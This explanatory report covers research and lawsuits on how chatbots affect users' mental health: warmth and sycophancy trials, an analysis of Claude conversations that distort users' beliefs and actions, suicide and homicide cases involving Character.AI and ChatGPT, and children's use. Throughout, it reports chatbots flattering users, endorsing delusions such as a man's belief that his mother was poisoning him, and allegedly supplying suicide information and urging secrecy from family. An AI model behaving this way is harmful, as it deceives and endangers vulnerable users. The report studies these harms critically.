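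Enjoyment moved the other way. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something while liking it less. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while enjoyment fell. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person developed this pattern. When the warm version discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, it was one extra person in every 11.

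The warmth made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety after four weeks. The trial therefore shows growing attachment without the harm that would make it dependence, at least within a month and in a general population. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. This pattern is not reassuring, because the median model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's default manner to the setting that produced the most attachment.

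*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with the games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Flattery may affect relationships more than warmth does. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 American adults in four groups over three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had none. People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in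 the neutral group, but they spent just as much time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of this to how users seem to compare the chatbot with other people. Users of the neutral version felt 0.56 points better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points among users of the sycophantic version. After three weeks of instant agreement, a friend who listens, disagrees and needs things explained may seem worse company. But satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the team chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Sycophantic and neutral replies differ most in such cases, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller.

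### Two weeks without AI

None of these trials compares regular users with similar people who stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day in the control group. A browser extension blocked the main services. The participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84.4% used it mostly for productivity.

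Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group, enough to move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

Some participants said they had turned to other people for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT, such as a recipe or ideas for work. If that is the explanation, a chatbot can make people lonelier even if they aren't attached to it, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked other people. This wouldn't be emotional dependence, and a company that searched its logs only for expressions of love would miss it.

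The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. By the final survey, 26% of the control group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which stood to earn far more. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users probably never enrolled. The time people had spent on AI each day made no difference to the effect, but those with the oldest accounts benefited most. This doesn't fit well with the idea that harm simply rises with daily hours.

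### Treatment and company

Chatbots also help some people, and the clearest evidence comes from products designed for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained for therapy, on 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use it for four weeks while the rest waited. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among those with access and by 2.6 points among those waiting. The advantage remained at eight weeks.

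People on a waiting list get neither attention nor hope of quick relief, so part of the difference may have little to do with Therabot's advice. Staff also monitored the conversations, a safeguard that general assistants don't offer. In an earlier trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) assigned 70 students aged 18 to 28 either to two weeks with Woebot, a program that chose among prewritten replies, or to an e-book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group.

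Companions can also relieve loneliness, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that a short conversation with a companion helped about as much as one with another person, and more than watching videos. In a separate experiment, daily conversations with the companion repeatedly eased loneliness over a week.

These results are compatible with the month-long trials that found no benefit. A conversation can make someone feel better for an evening without changing how lonely they generally are. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt better right after talking to the warmer versions than after talking to the colder ones, but this advantage shrank over the month and did not show in their answers to the wellbeing questionnaires. They also warn that their results apply to general assistants used for emotional support, not to chatbots trained as therapists.

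Relief and dependence can occur in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study of companion users that found a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Whether such a person is worse off depends partly on what the chatbot has replaced. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary, suggests that companions may help housebound people and let those with social anxiety practise conversation. A housebound widower with no visitors has few human conversations for a chatbot to replace. The general-population trials included few people like him, so they can't rule out a lasting benefit for him, or a severe loss if the company changes or withdraws the chatbot.

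### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that people were letting a chatbot think or act for them. Claude.ai is the consumer service of Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland, or their value judgements by pressing them into accepting that jobs matter more than wildlife. It might also distort their actions by drafting a public comment that doesn't reflect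 their view, which they submit because they are short of time.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measures the potential for distortion. A doctor has this potential with a patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and most of the patient's information about it, but a good doctor doesn't misuse it. The study counts distortion as actual only when the conversation contains a sign of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting having followed the chatbot's advice.

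One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The table gives the results as shares of all conversations.

| What is distorted | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Actual distortion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None |
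| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in many areas of life, to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Sharma and colleagues looked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate potential for it, which are more common, as well as in those with severe potential. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 therefore does not show that most of the severe cases involved actual distortion.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in an acute crisis. Distortion was more common when users were vulnerable, strongly attached to the chatbot, dependent on it for daily functioning, or treating it as an authority, though none of these is itself a distortion. Some users consulted Claude before almost every action, and one asked, "should I shower or eat first". About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe dependence of this kind came from people whose other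 sources of support had collapsed.

Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Claude claimed to know what a third person was thinking, or agreed too emphatically with something the user already believed, more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. Users usually asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answer.

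Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual distortion as a probable minimum, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot. But classifier errors could also inflate the figures. If the classifier wrongly found a distorted belief in one of every 2,000 ordinary conversations, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. In tests, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this check is too loose to rule out errors of that size. The figures are better read as evidence that distortion is rare but does occur than as exact rates, and they describe only Claude.

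A second set of data suggests that the problem grew during 2025. Ordinary conversations aren't kept for long, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, especially after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was gradual over several months, which the release alone wouldn't explain. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users will send a thumbs-down about broken code, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

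Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whichever kind it was. They also liked conversations in which they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average where a judgement or action had actually been distorted, but this is partly because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret.

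A developer that trained on such ratings alone would therefore encourage the behaviour. Anthropic's training doesn't seem to encourage it. The researchers tested a preference model (a program that scores replies during training) on 360 prompts written to invite this kind of deference. The model didn't favour replies that took over the user's judgement, but it didn't reliably give them lower scores either.

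### A scripted romance

In one pattern in the Claude data, users asked for romantic messages, sent them unchanged and came back for more. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. An invented user, Daniel, shows how the study would treat such a case.

Daniel has been on two dates with Maya and asks Claude why she took a day to answer him. Claude replies that she is testing his interest. It can't know this, so there is potential for a distorted belief. Daniel then asks whether her behaviour is fair and accepts Claude's answer that he deserves better, which creates potential for a distorted value judgement. Then he asks what to write, copies a cool, teasing message into his phone and sends it. He does this for three weeks. Even if things were going badly, the study would so far record only potential distortion.

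Maya ends it, saying he seems like a different person from the one she met. Daniel returns to Claude and types that the messages weren't him and that he should have trusted his instincts. The study would now count this as an actual distorted action. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 real cases like this, including messages to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. Users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study would have missed Daniel's case if he had told a friend instead of Claude.

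Daniel's regret is good evidence, but it could have two causes. He may regret sending words that weren't his, or he may regret only that they failed, as people also do with messages they wrote themselves. If Maya had liked the messages, Daniel might never have complained, but she would have been growing fond of him because of messages he didn't write. By the study's definition, his actions would still have been distorted if he cares about being honest with her.

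### Choosing to defer

Daniel wanted the scripts, and nobody tricked him into asking for them. If an adult knowingly lets a chatbot decide for them, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

People often defer to others, as when they let a doctor choose a treatment or a friend order for the table. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and mention adults who willingly enter relationships in which they give up authority. They also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Someone who finds decisions exhausting may live better with fewer of them, and the person who asked whether to shower or eat first might otherwise have done neither. Forbidding this for their own good would replace their judgement with a regulator's. People also don't accept all the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which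 people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when the reasons given were bad.

A choice can be voluntary and still leave someone worse off, as gambling shows. The product may also have shaped the choice. In Kirk and colleagues' study, warmer chatbots increased people's wish for AI companionship. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Someone who defers to a chatbot about their marriage also has little of the protection that a patient gets from a doctor's training, professional rules and duty to act in the patient's interest.

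So far there is little sign that chatbots make better personal decisions than their users, which might outweigh these worries if it were true. Sharma and colleagues note that most people in the national trial followed a chatbot's personal advice, but doing so had no discernible long-term benefit for their wellbeing.

Deferring to an AI seems harmless when the person understands roughly how it produces its advice, defers only on certain matters and can take the decision back. It becomes harmful when one of these conditions isn't met and the person loses something they care about. Letting Claude plan the week's dinners easily meets all three. Daniel's case doesn't meet the first, because he mistook a guess about Maya's feelings for knowledge. The third is the hardest to check from outside, since someone who has stopped making their own decisions may not find out that they can't resume until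 they try.

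## Suicide and violence: when a chatbot can be called a cause

Some people have died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and a few have killed others. Their relatives often have a transcript, which shows what the chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it. Most of the disagreement about these deaths concerns that second question. (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can contact a crisis line. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour.)

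### Three cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her complaint and quotes some of his messages. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and had a romance with one of them. He once wrote to that character that the world was cruel, but he would keep living so that they could be together. In his last messages, he asked what the character would say if he could come home right now, and it urged him to.

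Those words come from the chat record. Garcia alleges that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, and that it caused his withdrawal, his trouble at school and his death. A therapist who did not know about Character.AI had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents had taken away his phone five days before he died.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT went from helping with his homework to being his "confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They also allege that it gave him information about methods, helped him write a note and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of what he was planning. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had pointed him to help more than 100 times. It argued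 that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (filing quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). His parents accept that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help, so the dispute is about what else it wrote and how much that contributed to his death.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, aged 83, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. In them, ChatGPT treated the poisoning story as credible, told him that he was not insane and put his risk of being deluded at "near zero".

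The bank that administers Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT built her son's suspicions into an imaginary world that took over his life. But police reports of his drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts go back to 2018, four years before ChatGPT existed. He also chose which conversations to post, and may have left out replies that contradicted him.

### Four claims that people run together

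Someone who says that a chatbot caused a death may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | The three cases |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot failed to help | A transcript, and an agreed standard for a safe reply | Alleged for Setzer and Raine; in Soelberg's posts, ChatGPT reassured him about his sanity |
| It supplied information that the person used | A transcript, and evidence that the person relied on it | Alleged for Raine |
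| It encouraged the act | A transcript, read in context | Ambiguous for Setzer, disputed for Raine; ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's suspicions, which is not the same as endorsing a killing |
| The death would not have happened without it | Evidence about the rest of the person's life | Alleged in all three cases, proved in none |

A failure to help causes a death only if help would have worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to his family's lawsuit, he had asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). Whether an alert would have saved him depends on who in Lebanon would have received it, what they would have done, and whether the effect of their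 help would have lasted several weeks.

Information from a chatbot matters most when the person couldn't easily have found it elsewhere. OpenAI says that Raine also got information about suicide from a website and from another company's AI. If so, he probably didn't need ChatGPT for it. His parents could answer that a chatbot removes more obstacles than a web page because it responds to a person's own circumstances. Research on suicide gives this some support, since acute crises are often short and a delay can save a life.

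Encouragement is the most serious accusation, and US law already punishes some people for it. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for encouraging a friend's suicide. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, discuss the case as a precedent for treating words as a weapon. But Carter understood what she was urging, which can't be assumed of software.

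It can also be hard to tell whether a message encourages suicide. "Come home" looks like an invitation to die to a reader who knows how Setzer died, but it may have been an ordinary next line in the love story the model was continuing. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, writes only that Setzer "arguably" took the replies as encouragement. As with abuse, the company's responsibility needn't depend on what the model meant. A product that lets children conduct romances should be able to detect when a child may be talking about dying.

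Soelberg's conversations show that a chatbot can make violence more likely without mentioning it. A man who believes his mother is poisoning him may think he has to defend himself, so a reply that agrees that she is also strengthens his apparent reason to hurt her.

The fourth claim is independent of the other three. A chatbot might encourage the suicide of a man who would have died that night anyway. Another might never mention suicide, but take up the evenings a lonely woman would otherwise have spent with a friend who would have noticed something was wrong. Only the second chatbot changed whether the person died, although the first behaved far worse.

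### What the number of deaths can show

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization's recent estimates put the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT affected nobody's risk, and its users died by suicide at the global rate, the expected number of deaths among them each year would be:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000

That is almost 300 a day. Nearly all of these people would have used ChatGPT in the week or so before they died, simply because they used it every week. Many would have written to it about their despair, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal thinking in their messages.

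The true figure could be much higher or lower, because users are not a cross-section of the world's population and suicide rates differ greatly by age, sex and country. If the rate among users were a third below the global average, the expected number would still be 72,000, far more than the deaths reported in the news. Even thousands of reported deaths among users would therefore not show that ChatGPT had caused any of them.

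Companies also can't treat the small number of lawsuits as reassurance, because a family has to find the conversations, connect them with the death and then find a lawyer before it can sue. Habib's relatives waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators had his devices. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 1,080 deaths a year. National statistics would probably not reveal them, because suicide rates often change by more than 1% from year to year for other reasons.

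The argument therefore has to rest on both what the chatbot wrote and what would otherwise have happened. A transcript, however terrible, shows only what the chatbot wrote. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 10,000 people in a certain kind of crisis die within a year, and that an encouraging chatbot raises this to 150 without saving anyone. Then 50 of the 150 deaths would not have happened without it. But all 150 families would have similar transcripts, and nobody could tell which deaths were the additional 50.

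For each family, the probability that the chatbot caused the death would be one in three. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so every family would lose if it had only the statistics, even though the chatbot had caused a third of the deaths. More generally, if a chatbot multiplies the risk by R, the probability that it caused a given death is 1 − 1/R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. Nobody has measured R for any chatbot, so families have to rely on details of the individual case, such as a diary, a change of plans or a quoted piece of advice.

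### The argument for causation, step by step

To hold a company responsible for a suicide, a family needs four premises:

1. The chatbot sent harmful messages, or failed to send protective ones.
2. The company could have foreseen this and prevented it by a reasonable change to its product.
3. The messages changed what the person believed, felt or did.
4. Without that change, the person would probably not have died.

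OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help counts against the first premise, because it shows that ChatGPT did not simply ignore Raine's condition. But those referrals don't make up for a harmful reply, particularly if ChatGPT advised him to hide the signs from his family, as his parents allege. The figure also supports the parents' second premise. If ChatGPT referred him to help that often, the system must have detected a risk repeatedly, yet the conversations continued. The parents stress in their complaint that OpenAI was able to stop dangerous conversations or flag them for human review.

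The safeguards may also have weakened as the conversations grew longer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this could happen, which makes the parents' account plausible but doesn't establish what happened in their son's conversations. He died four months before the acknowledgement, so his parents would still have to show that the company knew of the problem earlier, or should have known.

OpenAI's main reply to the second premise is that Raine broke its rules. PC Gamer quotes the company attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, the rules required minors to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and banned all users from using it for suicide or self-harm or getting around its safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports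 that OpenAI also says he repeatedly disguised his intentions, for instance by claiming to be developing a fictional character.

This reply is weak when the misuse was predictable. A company that forbids using its chatbot for self-harm evidently expects some people to try. It can just as easily predict that teenagers will use a tool that does homework, with or without permission, and that some users will say a question is for a story. The reply would be stronger if a user had deceived the system in ways a careful company couldn't have anticipated. Judging how far Raine did so would require the full transcript.

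The families argue that design choices led to their relatives' deaths. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents some of them, told The San Francisco Focal that these were "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Raine's parents allege more specifically that OpenAI removed a safeguard that would have ended conversations about suicide, and told the model to assume that users had good intentions. Internal documents could confirm or refute this, so it is easier to test than a general complaint about intimacy. OpenAI has since added parental controls and alerts to a trusted person. These show that more protection was technically possible, but not that it would have saved Raine.

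Evidence for the third premise has to come partly from outside the chat. Setzer wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character and felt he had fallen in love with her. Soelberg called ChatGPT his best friend and gave it a name. Such material makes it hard to conclude that the chatbots had no influence. But Joe Simpson, one of the forensic psychiatrists in Frances and colleagues' discussion, expects companies to argue that heavy use was a symptom of the illness and not its cause, as sceptics do about delusions. He thinks experts will have to argue this case by case.

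The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. According to OpenAI, Raine had recurring suicidal thoughts "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT", which is evidence of a serious risk that the company did not create. But most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, and he had lived with his for years, so the thoughts alone do not explain why he died when he did. ChatGPT might be the explanation, but there are other possibilities. He had lost his place on the basketball team, and a worsening illness had led him to switch to online schooling.

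American courts generally hold that someone who injures an unusually fragile person, including one who was already ill, is responsible for the full injury, even if a sturdier person would have been fine. The plaintiff must still prove causation. Under California's standard test, the company's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. It needn't be the only cause, but it usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened anyway.

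Setzer's case shows how uncertain causation can be even when the messages are vivid. His attachment to the character seems to have played a part in his decision to end his life, but in one message during those months he named her as his reason to go on living. Without Character.AI, he might have been less isolated and still be alive, or he might have been just as unhappy and lost something that was keeping him going. Some evidence supports the first possibility, since his parents noticed his withdrawal only after he had started using the app, but the record doesn't rule out the second.

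### When the victim is someone else

Some of the companies' defenses don't work when a user kills another person. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, was not bound by any terms of use just because she was his mother, and she was not to blame for his drinking. But a company can still say that the killer made his own decision, which makes the company's contribution more remote.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University after consulting ChatGPT about the attack. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI, which has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anybody (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow says ChatGPT helped him plan, so her main claim is that it supplied information. To prove that the information made a difference, she would need evidence that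 he couldn't or wouldn't have got it elsewhere.

Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the attacker's account because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. The accusation is mainly about how people at OpenAI responded to the posts, and less about anything ChatGPT wrote. If OpenAI had alerted the police, they might have intervened, or they might have found too little to act on.

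Chatbots may also be less prepared for violent statements than for suicidal ones. This was the case in the 19 users' logs, where they seldom discouraged violence. Developers have worked for years on replies to suicidal users. A user who says that others are plotting against them presents a different problem, because the chatbot must avoid both confirming the plot and helping with an attack.

### People whom chatbots have helped

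Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

The survey can't show how many of the thirty would have attempted suicide without Replika. It also can't include anyone who used Replika and died, so it would produce testimonials even if the app did more harm than good. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because families don't sue when a death is prevented. A grateful user's explanation deserves as much scepticism as a grieving family's, though both may still be right.

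Other evidence suggests that chatbots can help people in distress. Therabot reduced symptoms of depression in a randomised trial, though under staff supervision. Even with the 19 users who reported harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in more than half of their replies to suicidal messages. Chatbots are also available when friends may be asleep, and some people will tell them things they are too ashamed to tell a doctor.

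None of this settles whether a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose that chatbots prevented 2% of the 108,000 expected suicides, or 2,160 deaths, and caused additional deaths equal to 1%, or 1,080. A ban would then increase total deaths, but 1,080 families would still be right that a chatbot caused their relative's death. They could also reasonably ask whether the company could have prevented that death while keeping the benefit.

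### What the courts have decided

None of the cases in the table has produced a finding that a chatbot company is liable for a death.

| Case | Who sued | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | Sewell Setzer's mother | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Four other cases in Colorado, New York and Texas | Families of Character.AI users | The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
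| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, San Francisco | Users and families, in 33 suits | Pending |
| State cases against OpenAI | Florida, eight states in October, Oregon in November | Pending |
| Florida State University shooting, federal court in Florida | A victim's widow | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case |

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so Conway did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Setzer's death, or even whether it had the faults Garcia described.

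The ruling still mattered because Character.AI had tried to end the case on free-speech grounds. According to AEI, its lawyers argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Conway replied that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech (WUFT (2025)). She allowed product-liability claims over defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not over ideas expressed in it. She also accepted that a company releasing such an app could owe a duty of care because the risk was foreseeable.

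Goldman thinks much of this is wrong. He argues that words put together are speech by definition, whoever or whatever composed them. He also argues that the judge's distinction fails because nobody can describe a defect in a chat app without discussing what the app expresses. This second objection is too broad, since a missing age check can be described without quoting any messages. It is stronger against a claim that the character was too affectionate.

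The settlement ended the case before a jury could hear it. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Court papers in the five settled cases did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

A settlement is a contract to stop litigating. No judge or jury weighs the evidence, and the result doesn't bind courts in other cases. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but it may also settle a case it expects to win. If it sees a 10% chance of having to pay $50 million and expects a trial to cost $4 million, fighting the case would cost it $9 million on average, so it would save money by settling for $8 million. A parent with a strong case may also settle to avoid years of hearings about their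 child's death.

Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer through a court-supervised sale. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A Chapter 11 filing normally pauses private lawsuits against a company but does not determine whether the claims are true. The founders and Google, whom Garcia had also sued, are not part of the bankrupt company.

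The most important remaining cases are in California. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI that allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and supplied information about self-harm (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). There are now 33 suits. Microsoft is also a defendant, and Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

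One dispute there is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would probably have to prove negligence. Either way, the families would have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

The states have an easier case to make than the families, because a state can win a deception claim by showing that OpenAI misled the public about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A state victory would therefore not settle the question of causation, which is the hardest one for the families. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. These eight states mainly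 accuse the company of calling its products safe, particularly to parents, when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking at least $2 billion in damages and stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

Frances and colleagues think two jury verdicts from March 2026 are encouraging for the families. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million after finding Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for concealing risks to children. The verdicts suggest that juries will hold technology companies responsible for how they design a product, but both cases concerned social media, and neither jury had to decide whether something a chatbot wrote had caused a death.

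## Children: what chatbots say to them, and whether the risk is greater

The lawsuits over chatbots can't show whether the same chatbot is riskier for a teenager than for an adult. Many of the best-known ones concern teenagers, but that may be partly because a child's death gets more attention than an adult's.

### How many children use chatbots, and for what

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, about three in ten of them daily, although only about half of parents thought their teenager did. Teenagers had used chatbots to look for information (57%), get help with schoolwork (54%) and have fun (47%). Fewer had used them to chat casually (16%) or to seek emotional support or advice (12%). The United States has roughly 21 million people of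 this age, so 12% is about 2.5 million.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. ChatGPT, the product children named most often, requires users to be at least 13.

In the same survey, 37% of children who used any kind of AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children. Even the 32% is much higher than Pew's 12%, probably because mentioning a quarrel with a friend counts as discussing a personal problem but not necessarily as seeking emotional support. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a national survey of almost 11,000 teenagers, 25% of whom had used chatbots for mental health support. The share of young people who confide in chatbots therefore ranges from about an eighth to a third, depending on the question asked.

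CHC, a children's mental health organisation in California, reports that 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion, but this includes those who tried one only once. About a third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romantic role-play.

### Why a child might be more vulnerable

The same reply might be more dangerous to a child than to an adult because the child may be worse at judging what a chatbot is, more prone to attachment, and less able to get help. These problems call for different limits. A clearer label, for example, might help a child who doesn't understand the software, but it would do little for one who understands it and is lonely.

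The evidence on judgement is best for younger children, and most of it predates today's chatbots. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (Kahn and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 or 15 spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that people secretly controlled. Afterwards, most believed it had feelings and could be a friend. The 15-year-olds believed this less than the younger children did, so the tendency seems to weaken with age, but it had not disappeared by 15. According to an Associated Press report published by PBS, 13- and 14-year-olds trust a chatbot's advice more than older teenagers do.

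Common Sense Media found that only 35% of children said AI can't tell true from false. This is weak evidence of poor judgement. Current models often can tell the difference, though not reliably, so a child who said AI can may have had a reasonable view. The survey also had no adult group, and many adults might have answered the same way.

Researchers often fill this gap with studies of the developing brain. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes young people as "uniquely vulnerable to manipulation" because of changes in their brains, and cites three works from 2005, 2012 and 2021, all published before ChatGPT existed. This research suggests that teenagers reason about as well as adults by around 16 when they are calm, but that their self-control in emotional situations takes longer to mature. If that carries over to chatbots, a 16-year-old could understand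 that a companion is software and still be unable to stop talking to it.

Acceptance by others matters a great deal in adolescence, and a chatbot offers it without any risk of rejection. *I am here for you* (2025) tested this appeal by having young adolescents read two conversations about a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. The conversations covered the same topics at almost the same length, but in one the chatbot wrote like a committed friend, and in the other it was supportive while stating that AI has no feelings. The friend-like style appealed to adolescents, particularly those who were socially or emotionally vulnerable.

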